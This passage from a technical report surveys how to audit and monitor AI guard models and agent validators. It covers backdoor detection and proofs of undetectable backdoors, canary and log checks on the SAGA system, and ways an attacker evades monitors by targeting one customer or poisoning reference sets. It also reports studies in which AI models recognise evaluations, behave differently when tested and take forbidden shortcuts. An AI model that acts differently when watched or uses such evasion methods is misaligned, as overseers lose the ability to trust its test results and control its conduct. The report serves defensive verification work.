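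Those researchers could measure how much of the backdoor remained because they knew the trigger, which the invoice company would not know. The company could check that the modified guard model still catches its known fraudulent invoices, but it would have no direct way to tell whether the removal had worked. Pruning would also probably make the model miss more ordinary fraud.

Reversing the suspicious changes is no more reliable. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the detection method had examined, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. The method had found traces of the trigger, but other parts of the model were enough to carry out the behaviour.

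### Tests on guard models

None of these evaluations inspected a purpose-built guard model such as Llama Guard. The classifiers in *ToxScreen* are the closest, because they give the same kind of verdict, but they started as general chat models. The *Rapid Poison* experiments have already planted hidden behaviour in a real guard model, Llama Guard 4.

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the model | Result on backdoored models | Clean models flagged |
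|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Test prompts | Found 36 of 41 with a fixed response, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 |
| *ToxScreen*, candidate search | The unwanted behaviour and a list that includes the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | No overall rate |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean public model and ordinary prompts | Ranking better than chance for 8 of 8 | No overall rate |
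| Khilar | The base model and several clean fine-tunes | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 after correction |

The unwanted behaviour in a guard model is fairly obvious, so the auditor can look for anything that turns "unsafe" into "safe" and does not have to imagine every way the model could misbehave, as with a chat model. The first useful experiment would be to plant known backdoors in several guard models and test these methods on them and on clean copies, without telling the testers which is which.

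### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a model can contain a backdoor that no practical inspection can find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

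What can be proved depends on what the auditor is able to see.

**Testing outputs.** Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. An auditor who can submit inputs and read the verdicts cannot efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The trigger works like a digital signature, which the model can verify but only the holder of the private key can create. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures depend on the same assumption, so if it were false, the signatures on the company's packages could be forged too.

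Access to the weights would not help the auditor find the trigger in this case, but it might reveal that the model contains an unexplained extra mechanism, because the construction is not designed to hide the signature check.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two kinds of simple network with a single hidden layer. Even auditors who have all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell whether such a network has a backdoor, because the dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar problems. The other proof assumes that a certain kind of faint pattern in random data is hard to detect.

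Khilar summarises later extensions by two groups. Choudhary and colleagues obtained a similar result for pretrained image models. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, for a class of deep networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor. These results rule out any inspection method that works for every possible network, but they do not cover a language model fine-tuned into a guard model.

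Retraining is not guaranteed to remove hidden behaviour either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network into a somewhat larger one that gives the same answers and does not change under ordinary gradient-based training. An auditor would at least notice that the weights had stayed the same.

They also suggest ways to reduce the risk without detecting the backdoor. If a customer pays someone else only to carry out a standard training procedure, the customer can supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer used them. The customer can also average the model's verdicts over slightly altered copies of each input. This can neutralise a trigger that makes only a small change to the input, but a larger one may survive.

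### When defence is possible

Christiano and colleagues give the defender an easier task. Instead of deciding whether a whole model is backdoored, the defender has to decide whether one particular input activates a backdoor. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f and the distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance selects the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function g that gives a different verdict on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
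4. The defender receives either f with a random input or g with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who saw it before choosing both functions could make the clean and backdoored cases look exactly alike.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly

1 − c · d · ε

and never less than one half, where c is a constant. The number d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of labels. If c is 1, d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender loses about 0.1% of the time. If d is 10 million, the formula guarantees nothing better than guessing. Large language models have so many parameters that a bound based on d says little about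 them, as Kaneko notes.

The defender's strategy is easier to apply than the formula. In the invoice example, the company would use the suspect guard model to label random ordinary invoices, then train several new models, each on a small sample of them. Most samples would contain no triggered invoice, so most of the new models would learn only the normal behaviour. If most of the new models disagreed with the suspect model about an incoming invoice, the company would hold the payment. The new models would also make ordinary mistakes, which would cause false alarms.

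This strategy is efficient if the class of functions can be learned efficiently. Some classes, such as decision trees, allow a faster defence. A decision tree sorts an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series. If inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a billion reaches a particular endpoint after 30 tests. The defender can therefore reject any input that requires unusually many tests.

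Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. A defence therefore has to exploit how a particular kind of model works or how the attacker gained access.

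#### Attackers who control only the training labels

Kaneko considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. This attacker cannot give a backdoor the secrecy of a digital signature, because the backdoor works only if the training procedure learns the hidden condition from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the condition too.

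Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret condition was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when Kaneko used a condition based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The defender needs examples that the backdoor affects, correctly labelled by whether they meet the condition. Kaneko does not prove that anyone can find these efficiently. The result also does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or manipulate the random numbers, as in the work of Goldwasser and colleagues. It applies best to an outsider who slips mislabelled invoices into an honest supplier's training data, since a dishonest supplier has more ways to insert a backdoor.

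### What a clean result is worth

The impossibility theorems show that an auditor cannot detect some backdoors, but attackers do not have to use those. Someone who poisons a dataset with a fixed phrase leaves traces that current methods can often find. Similarly, malware scanners catch many attacks even though no scanner can recognise every possible malicious program.

A clean result should therefore reduce the auditor's suspicion without removing it. Suppose one guard model in 100 has a backdoor, and the scanner finds 88% of them with no false alarms. After a clean scan, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. If half of the backdoors are of a kind the scanner cannot find, and it finds 88% of the rest, the chance falls only to about 1 in 180. The auditor usually doesn't know what proportion of backdoors the scanner cannot find, and attackers can raise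 it by adapting to popular scanners.

For the invoice company, inspection makes most sense when it adopts a guard model and whenever the weights change. It could begin by searching for words and reference numbers that make the model label known fraudulent invoices "safe", which doesn't require a clean copy of the model. If the supplier names the base model, the company can also compare the two models' weights. It should keep every fraudulent invoice that the guard model approved, because it may need them as labelled examples to work out a hidden condition later.

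## Testing and monitoring a validator in operation

An attacker can replace a guard model after it passes inspection, and inspection misses some backdoors. A company therefore also needs to check its validators' verdicts during operation. It can send the validators test requests with known answers, or compare what they did with an independent record of what they should have done. Laws and colleagues tried both approaches on SAGA, a system that governs which AI agents may contact each other.

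### The SAGA Provider and the ways it can cheat

SAGA relies on a central service called the Provider, which registers users and confirms their identities through an outside service. Each user then registers agents and gives each one a contact policy, rules on which other agents may contact it and how often. The user also deposits a stock of one-time keys for each agent.

Suppose the company's invoice agent wants to question a supplier's agent about a bill:

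1. The invoice agent asks the Provider for the supplier agent's contact details.
2. The Provider checks the supplier agent's contact policy and how many contacts it has already had.
3. If the policy permits the contact, the Provider sends the details with a single one-time key and updates the counter.
4. The two agents use the key to set up an access token, which expires after a certain time or number of requests. The invoice agent then has to go back to the Provider.

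Three parts of the Provider can become malicious: the protocol manager (which handles messages), the access control engine (which decides on contacts) and the database. Laws and colleagues carried out 16 attacks, seven from the protocol manager, two from the engine and seven from the database. The table gives some examples.

| Hostile part | What it does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol manager | Skips the identity check for a new user | Nobody can trace that user's agents to a person |
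| Protocol manager | Discards a request to revoke an agent but reports success | A rogue agent stays active |
| Protocol manager | Hands over all of an agent's one-time keys | The recipient can start new contacts without asking the Provider |
| Access control engine | Approves a contact that the policy forbids | A malicious agent reaches its target |
| Database | Applies a policy change to the wrong agent | The owner's rules have no effect |
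| Database | Copies users' email addresses for the attacker | The attacker can send targeted phishing messages |

A user who tries to revoke a rogue agent and receives the usual confirmation has no reason to try again.

### Canary requests with known answers

Any user can audit the Provider with canary requests, which need no special access. Laws and colleagues call this method SAGA-AUD. In each cycle, the auditor makes four checks.

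| Check | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Register a new user with invalid credentials | Refusal |
| Register an agent, revoke it and then try to reach it | Refusal |
| Register two agents whose policies forbid contact, and try to connect them | Refusal |
| Register two agents whose policies allow contact, and try to connect them | Connection |

The last check is necessary because a Provider that refused everything would pass the other three. A correctly working Provider should never fail any of the four checks, so a single wrong answer justifies an investigation. The auditor often cannot tell whether the fault is in the controller (the protocol manager and access control engine together) or the database.

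These checks test only the final outcome. A Provider that handed over all the one-time keys would still connect the two agents in the last check. An auditor who counted the keys would notice, and Laws and colleagues suggest adding more detailed checks of this kind.

The invoice company could test its gateway in much the same way. It could submit a payment above the limit, a payment to an account that does not match the supplier's file, a payment to a supplier it removed the day before, and an ordinary payment that should go through. It has to make sure a canary payment never reaches a stranger, for example by using bank accounts it owns.

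### How long detection takes

Let α be the probability that the Provider mistreats a given request, and q the probability that a check reveals the mistreatment if it happens to that check. One check then detects the attack with probability αq and misses it with probability 1 − αq. If the checks are independent, all m checks in a cycle miss it with probability (1 − αq)^m. The chance of detection per cycle is therefore

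s = 1 − (1 − αq)^m

On average, the first detection comes after 1/s cycles. If a new cycle starts every δ seconds, then

expected time to detection = δ / s

Laws and colleagues use four checks per cycle, a 15-second cycle and q = 1. For an attacker who mistreats one request in 100, s = 1 − 0.99⁴ = 0.0394, and the expected time is 15 / 0.0394 = 381 seconds, or about 6 minutes.

| Attack rate α | Chance of detection per cycle | Expected time | Time needed for a 99% chance |
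|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 20 seconds | 1 minute |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 6 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 0.001 | 0.40% | 63 minutes | 4.8 hours |

At low attack rates, s is roughly m × α × q, so an attacker who acts a tenth as often can expect to go undetected for about ten times as long. The auditor can compensate by running more checks or shortening the cycles. Under these settings, an attacker who accepts a 10% risk of discovery within a minute can mistreat at most about 0.7% of requests.

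Laws and colleagues tested the method on a malicious controller that corrupted 30% of requests. They left out attacks on identity checks, so only three of the four checks could detect anything. The formula predicts 12 useful checks and 3.6 detections in one minute, and they report that the results matched their prediction.

The simulated attacker treated all users alike, which favours the auditor. If an attacker mistreats only requests from one supplier, α is zero for everyone else's canaries, and the expected time to detection with those canaries is infinite. The formula also assumes that the Provider cannot recognise the auditor, but registering five agents every 15 seconds could give the auditor away, because few ordinary users do this.

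### Matching requests to database changes

The operator of the Provider's servers can use SAGA-MON to monitor every real request instead of sending test requests. A separate program called the verifier reads one log of the requests and responses between the Provider and its users, and another of the changes to the database. Each request carries a unique identifier, which also appears on the resulting database change.

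The verifier goes through both logs in order and keeps its own copy of what the database should contain. For example, if a user asks to revoke agent 17 and the Provider reports success, the verifier should find one change, which revokes agent 17.

| What the verifier finds | Type of attack |
|---|---|
| No matching change | Suppression |
| A change that no user requested | Injection |
| A matching change that revokes agent 71 instead | Tampering |

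The verifier also checks each decision about a contact. It looks up the policy, the counter and the remaining keys in its own copy to determine whether the Provider should have allowed it, so it can detect wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals.

A legitimate change may take a moment to reach the database log, so the verifier waits for a fixed window of time before it reports suppression. A longer window causes fewer false alarms but gives the attacker more time. Laws and colleagues model the delays with a log-normal distribution, in which most delays are short and a few are much longer. The operator chooses an acceptable false alarm rate and sets the window so that only that share of legitimate delays exceeds it. For a controller on the US east coast and a database on the west coast, a window of 100 milliseconds eliminated practically all false alarms.

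In the experiment, monitoring detected every attack after a brief delay. Unlike canaries, it checks every user's requests, including those of a user the attacker has singled out.

#### Which logs have to be trustworthy

Monitoring depends on a complete record of requests and responses. The operator can collect it with a trusted proxy in front of the Provider, so that traffic passes through the proxy before it reaches any hostile code. The operator can also record the encrypted traffic and require the Provider to supply the session keys. If the Provider withholds or falsifies a key, the verifier cannot decrypt the traffic and treats the failure as a sign of compromise.

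The verifier also needs the true contents of the database. A hostile database program could give false answers to queries, so Laws and colleagues recommend reading the database files directly from the disk. If the database runs as several copies, a majority of them must agree. An attacker who controlled the request log and most of the copies could make the log and the database match.

For simplicity, the prototype queried the database instead of reading its files, and the simulated attacker had compromised only the controller. The prototype's perfect detection rate is therefore weak evidence that it would detect a database returning false data to the verifier. The operator should also keep both logs where the validator's accounts cannot change them. In October, the LiteLLM attackers deleted the records of the release runs they had hijacked.

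#### Cost and data leaks

The system handled about 85% as many requests as unprotected SAGA with auditing, and about 95% as many with monitoring. The auditing figure depends on how often the auditor tests, and canaries made up a quarter of all traffic in this experiment.

Neither method detects data leaks. A Provider that copies every user's password for an attacker can still answer each canary correctly and make every requested database change. This limitation is serious because the validator malware of 2026 mainly stole credentials. A company has to look for such theft separately, for example by restricting and recording the validator's outgoing network connections.

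### Replaying the decisions of a rule engine

Because the rule library in the invoice example applies fixed rules, the company can rerun the previous day's invoices through a clean copy on another machine and investigate every decision that differs. The rerun uses real invoices, so it can expose a false approval that the attacker limited to a single supplier. The clean copy has to come from a version that predates the compromise or from an independent build, because two copies of the same malicious release would make the same decisions.

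Replaying decisions is unlikely to take too much computing time. Tallam measured decision times of less than ten microseconds in the core of a policy engine. At that speed, replaying a million decisions would take less than ten seconds.

To replay a payment correctly, the company has to store the rules that applied when the library checked it, or at least their digest and a way to retrieve them. Suppose the library approves a $4,800 payment on Monday, when the limit is $5,000, and the company lowers the limit to $4,000 on Tuesday. If the company replays the payment on Wednesday under the current rules, the clean copy will reject it and cause a false alarm.

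According to Rhodes and Kang's *Proof of Execution* (2026), replaying a decision requires a record of the rules, the versions of the software and tools, any random seeds, and every outside input that influenced the decision. For the rule library, those inputs include the supplier's file as it was at the time. If a rule also looks up an exchange rate on the internet and nobody records the answer, the replay may give a different verdict even though the record is intact.

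In the prototype, recording and checking added about 2.7 milliseconds per task. This was 66% of the time for a very short task but 4.4% for a batch of 50 tasks running in parallel. A typical record took 1.1 KB, so 10,000 tasks a day would produce about 330 MB of records over 30 days. The stored inputs, such as documents a language model has read, can take 10 to 100 times as much space.

Rhodes and Kang also injected 10,000 traces in which an action had bypassed the gateway and 10,000 with an altered record. Their software rejected all of them and none of the unaltered traces. They acknowledge that the design guarantees this result as long as the attacker cannot forge signatures, so the test shows that the software works as intended but does not measure how well it would resist a skilled attacker.

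An attacker can also avoid replay by leaving an action out of the record. Rhodes and Kang therefore let only one component hold the credentials for making changes, and it must wait for the recorder's confirmation before it acts. In the invoice example, only one program would hold the banking credentials, and it would pay nothing until the recorder had stored the decision. The company could also compare its bank statements with the records to find payments with no recorded decision. A replay still approves any payment that the rules allow, including one that a badly written rule allows by mistake.

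#### Replaying a language model

Language models do not always give the same answer twice, so replay is a less exact test for them. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, compared repeated answers from nine models at seven providers and found a 5.8-fold difference in reproducibility. A mismatch that is harmless for one model may therefore be suspicious for another.

If many replays match, they put a limit on how often the service departs from the expected model. Suppose the company replays n randomly chosen requests and all of them match. With a chance c of being wrong, it can conclude that the share of differing answers, ε, satisfies

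ε ≤ 1 − c^(1/n)

For c = 5% and n = 100, the limit is about 3%. The company would need about 30,000 matching replays to lower it to one in 10,000.

### What a signed decision record proves

Replay is only as reliable as the records it uses, so a company may want its validators to sign them. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes an experimental format with separate records for the decision, the instruction to carry it out, the execution and the observed effect. Each record in a chain contains the digest of the one before it, which exposes any later change to an old record.

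A valid signature proves which key holder reported a verdict, but not that the verdict was right. Suppose an attacker controls the gateway and its signing key, and the gateway issues this record:

> Invoice 4711: account number matches the supplier's file. Release payment.

The signature is valid even if the gateway never compared the account numbers. Abak states that a key holder can sign a false report or leave out events.

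An attacker could also delete the latest records unnoticed, because the remaining chain would still be consistent. AIREP's highest level of assurance therefore requires an independent witness to sign the newest digest and the length of the chain. If the chain is later shorter than the witnessed length, records are missing. The witness cannot tell whether the records were accurate.

Once the gateway has signed a false verdict on invoice 4711, the attacker cannot quietly change it, and replaying the check with a clean rule library can reveal that the verdict was wrong. The company can also compare the digest of the payment the gateway approved with the digest of the payment the banking interface reports making. If the gateway approved $480 and the interface paid $4,800, the digests will differ. This comparison is useful only if the same attacker doesn't control both programs.

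A valid AIREP record may not be enough to replay a validator's decision. The format lets the validator name the policy it applied but does not require the exact version, so the company should add that requirement.

### Monitoring a guard model

A guard model has no written rules that the company could check a verdict against, and it makes mistakes even when it has not been compromised. If it normally misses 2% of fraudulent invoices, one missed canary is weak evidence of compromise. The company can instead check whether the model's verdicts change over time or differ from those of a trusted copy.

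#### Running the same reference set repeatedly

The most direct way to find changes is to send the guard model the same labelled invoices at regular intervals. *RADE* measures the difference between two versions as the share of requests x for which the outcome g(x) changes, according to *RADE* (2026):

D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))

Suppose the guard model flags 100 of 1,000 reference invoices in both January and February. Its flag rate has stayed at 10%, but 12 invoices have changed from "suspicious" to "acceptable" and another 12 have changed the other way. D is therefore 24 / 1,000, or 2.4%, and the company has 24 invoices to examine. Some of the changes may be improvements.

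If the company runs the guard model itself with fixed weights and settings, D should be close to zero. Larger changes are common in services that a provider runs. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which scores from the Perspective API, a toxicity detection service, changed enough over time to alter the ranking of the models being evaluated. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a reference result also goes out of date, with no visible sign, when the provider changes the model or its settings. The company therefore has to repeat the test even if the provider announces no update.

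*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) did this on a larger scale. The researchers collected 3,121 texts about 421 social issues and submitted them every two weeks to OpenAI's moderation service and to chat models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse many more requests about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began to refuse requests about medication abortion. OpenAI had not announced either change, and the researchers could suggest reasons but not confirm them. Both changes were in chat models, not the moderation service.

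Some guard models return a score as well as a label, and the score can reveal smaller changes. The closest tested method is log probability tracking by Chauvin and colleagues. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if the difference between two days' results was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. Even with this rule, they found 0.86 suspected changes per service per year. No provider confirmed any of them, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

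#### Flag rates on live traffic

The company can also track how many real invoices the guard model flags. This requires no labels, but the flag rate may change because the invoices have changed. A wave of fraud, for example, will raise it even if the guard model is working perfectly. A fixed reference set helps to separate changes in the invoices from changes in the guard model.

Overall figures can hide a change that affects only one category. In a test of *DriftGuard* (2026), a monitoring system for toxic comments, the measure for all comments stayed below its alarm level, but the rate of attacks on people's identity rose by 3.25 percentage points and set off a separate alarm. The comments had changed rather than the detector, but the same problem would arise if an attacker altered how a guard model treats one supplier. The company should therefore track flag rates by supplier and invoice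 type, although rates for small groups will vary more by chance.

#### When an update shifts the threshold

The best measurements of monitoring after an update come from Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They studied guardrails that use a small probe to read a language model's activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probe or threshold.

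The main results cover 18 tests on 16 public model updates. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts, never changed by more than 0.0058.

For example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so 1% of them exceed it. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, about 15% of harmless prompts will exceed the threshold. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same because the scores of harmful prompts rise equally.

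Shire and Kim compared ways of detecting such changes across different layers of the models. They counted a case as damaged if the false positive rate had doubled or halved. A check based on the AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the damaged cases. A second check estimated the new false positive rate from the average and spread of the scores for stored harmless prompts. It flagged 91.8% of the damaged cases and raised a false alarm in 10.2% of the others. A general statistical test for any difference in the scores flagged more of the damaged cases, but its false alarm rate was 45.7%.

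Shire and Kim also tested an attacker who controls the update and tries to make the probe miss one of three categories of harmful prompts. The attack succeeded for one category, in three of five training runs. Neither the AUROC check nor the estimated false positive rate revealed the successful attacks. A canary set of labelled harmful prompts from all three categories detected all three, but the researchers added this check after seeing the other results, so it needs an independent test. The result suggests that the invoice company's reference set should include known frauds of every type.

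An attacker can also target the reference set. After an update, a company may reset the threshold so that 1% of its stored harmless prompts exceed it, or ten in a set of 1,000. If an attacker has slipped ten harmful prompts with very high scores into the set, those ten make up the full 1%, and the threshold rises to their level. In Shire and Kim's experiments, the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The company should record the digest of its reference set and check it before every reset.

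#### Comparing verdicts with a trusted copy

If the company has a trusted copy of the guard model, it can run the same invoices through that copy and the one in operation, then compare the verdicts. This works best if both copies use the same weights and settings. Otherwise, differences unrelated to tampering can cause many false alarms.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) measured such differences in reward models, which pick the better of two answers. Quantizing one model changed 2.68% of its decisions but lowered its accuracy by only 0.34 percentage points. A similar rate in a guard model would produce about 268 harmless disagreements per 10,000 invoices.

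Most of these changes affected close decisions. Let z be the distance between the original score and the point at which the decision changes, divided by the typical size of the rounding error. In a simple model of the rounding errors, the probability of a change is

P(change) = Φ(−z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is about 16% at z = 1, 2.3% at z = 2 and 0.003% at z = 4. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the changes occurred below z = 2. The company should therefore start with the disagreements in which the trusted copy was confident. If that copy considers an invoice clearly fraudulent and the running one labels it "safe", rounding is an unlikely explanation. An attacker who changes only borderline verdicts would be much harder to find.

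The comparison also has to allow for legitimate settings. *API-TAIL* reports that leaving one common group of settings out of the calibration raised the false alarm rate for the model developer's own service to 26.9% in one test. In 79% to 99% of audits, the method flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions. The company should ask the provider which settings it uses before treating a difference as an attack.

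#### Looking for a backdoor through ordinary behaviour

Monitoring would be much more effective if a backdoor left traces even when the trigger was absent. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report such traces in AI systems trained to play games and control simulated robots. They compare the probabilities a system assigns to its possible actions with the average and spread from clean runs. Backdoored systems showed more extreme deviations in single-player games, but their behaviour was unusually uniform in one competitive setting.

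The alarm threshold was the 95th percentile of the clean runs, so about 5% of clean runs would trigger it. A company running one such test a day could expect about 18 false alarms a year. The company would also need clean runs for comparison, which the buyer of a backdoored guard model may not have.

None of the monitoring studies planted a trigger in a working guard model and measured how long it took to find, and Yu and colleagues did not test guard models. Shire and Kim's malicious updates come closest, but they weakened detection of a whole category of harmful prompts. A backdoor that responds only to one unusual reference number would affect far fewer requests.

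## What testing and monitoring can miss

The calculation of detection times for SAGA assumes that a compromised Provider mistreats a random share of all requests and cannot tell an auditor from an ordinary user, but a real attacker has no reason to behave that way.

### Rare conditions

A clean run of n random tests puts a limit on a validator's failure rate, as matching replays do. If the validator gives the wrong verdict on a share p of requests, it passes every test with probability

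(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, the limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three in statistics, a company that runs 3,000 random tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A gateway that failed at that rate would still make 10,000 wrong decisions in a year of 10 million requests.

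If only one request in a million triggers the validator's misbehavior, 3,000 random tests have a 0.3% chance of including such a request. A gateway that handles about ten million requests a year would receive about ten of them in that time.

| Random tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Chance that the tests included a one-in-a-million condition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.01% |
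| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 9.5% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

The rule applies only to independent tests. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions in six wordings each, and treated the questions as the independent units because answers to different wordings of one question tend to agree. If a model passed all 180 prompts, the rule would give a limit of 1.7% if they were counted as 180 independent tests, but about 10% if they were counted as 30. A company that makes 3,000 canary requests from 50 templates has the same problem.

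A guard model's ordinary mistakes can hide the ones caused by a backdoor. If a clean model misses 2% of fraudulent invoices, it will miss about 60 in a fresh set of 3,000, and chance can easily move that number between 45 and 75. Ten extra misses caused by a backdoor would not stand out. Reusing the same 3,000 invoices removes most of this random variation, but it gives the company no new chance of hitting the trigger.

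The company can direct its tests at decisions an attacker would want to influence, such as payments to new bank accounts or amounts just under the limit. If it has 400 suppliers, it can test a fraudulent invoice from each, including small suppliers that a random sample would probably miss. This works only if the company guesses the kind of condition that triggers the backdoor. It has little chance of guessing a long secret string, and some backdoors provably can't be detected by any efficient test.

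### Attacks on a single customer

Suppose 2,000 companies of equal size use the same hosted gateway, and an attacker makes it mishandle half of one company's requests. The attack affects 0.025% of all requests, but 50% of the victim's and none of the other companies'. The victim would have a 94% chance of detecting the attack with four canary requests, but the other companies could not detect it with any number of their own.

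The xz-utils backdoor was similarly selective, since only the holder of one private key could use it. Laws and colleagues note that several of their attacks on SAGA harm only the users the attacker picks, sometimes permanently. SAGA allows one account per person, so a corrupted registration can keep the victim out even after the operator restores a clean Provider.

One remedy is for many customers to run audits, and Laws and colleagues suggest that auditors coordinate. However, each audit mainly protects the customer who runs it. If 50 of the 2,000 companies audit the gateway and the attacker picks a victim at random, the chance of picking one of the 50 is 2.5%.

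Customers can learn more from their audits by comparing results. If several of them send the gateway the same test request under the same rules, a different verdict for one customer needs an explanation. If customers run the software themselves, they can compare digests, which would expose a special version sent to only one of them. But the digests will still match if everyone has the same file and the condition that singles out the victim is inside it.

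Even the victim's own tests may fail if the attack affects only one kind of request, such as payments to a certain account.

### Tests that a system can recognise

The best-known example of software that recognised tests is Volkswagen's. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed such software in diesel cars. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a fixed, published pattern of speeds. According to the agency, the software detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

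More laboratory tests of Volkswagen's cars would have produced more good results. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. They published their measurements in 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted the deception.

Volkswagen's software needed only a few sensor readings and some ordinary code to recognise an emissions test. An attacker who controls a validator could add a similar check, even if the validator is a simple rule library. Trained models can also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

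#### Evidence from AI models

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In an early study, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked nine leading models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acted as an agent. Guessing would give 0.5 in both cases. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer material and 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Both studies asked the models directly, and Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted.

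Models themselves also raise the possibility that they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published findings on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. In the technical report behind the findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening, some faster than they expected.

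The 96% figure shows how often the model thought about being tested, which is different from how often it changed its behaviour as a result. The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A correct description and a false one moved the results in opposite directions.
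- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share hardly changed. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.
- Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse.

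Test results can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in use.

#### Whether this applies to guard models

These studies all tested general-purpose models. None examined whether a guard model can tell a canary request from a customer's request, so applying the findings to guard models is an inference.

Guard models may be able to detect when they are being tested. Developers often build them from open general-purpose models, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found evaluation awareness in a study of 37 open models from seven families. A model can also register a test without writing anything about it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple probe of internal activations could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

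On the other hand, a guard model usually returns a single label and has little opportunity to reason about its situation. Guard models also tend to be small, and the ability to recognize a test seems to grow with size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that smaller models react more to a test's format and larger ones more to its context. If that holds for guard models, a company should first make sure that its canaries have the same layout as real invoices.

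A guard model that has learned by accident to behave differently when it detects a test is probably less dangerous than one that an attacker has trained to do so. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave this way.

#### Making tests more realistic

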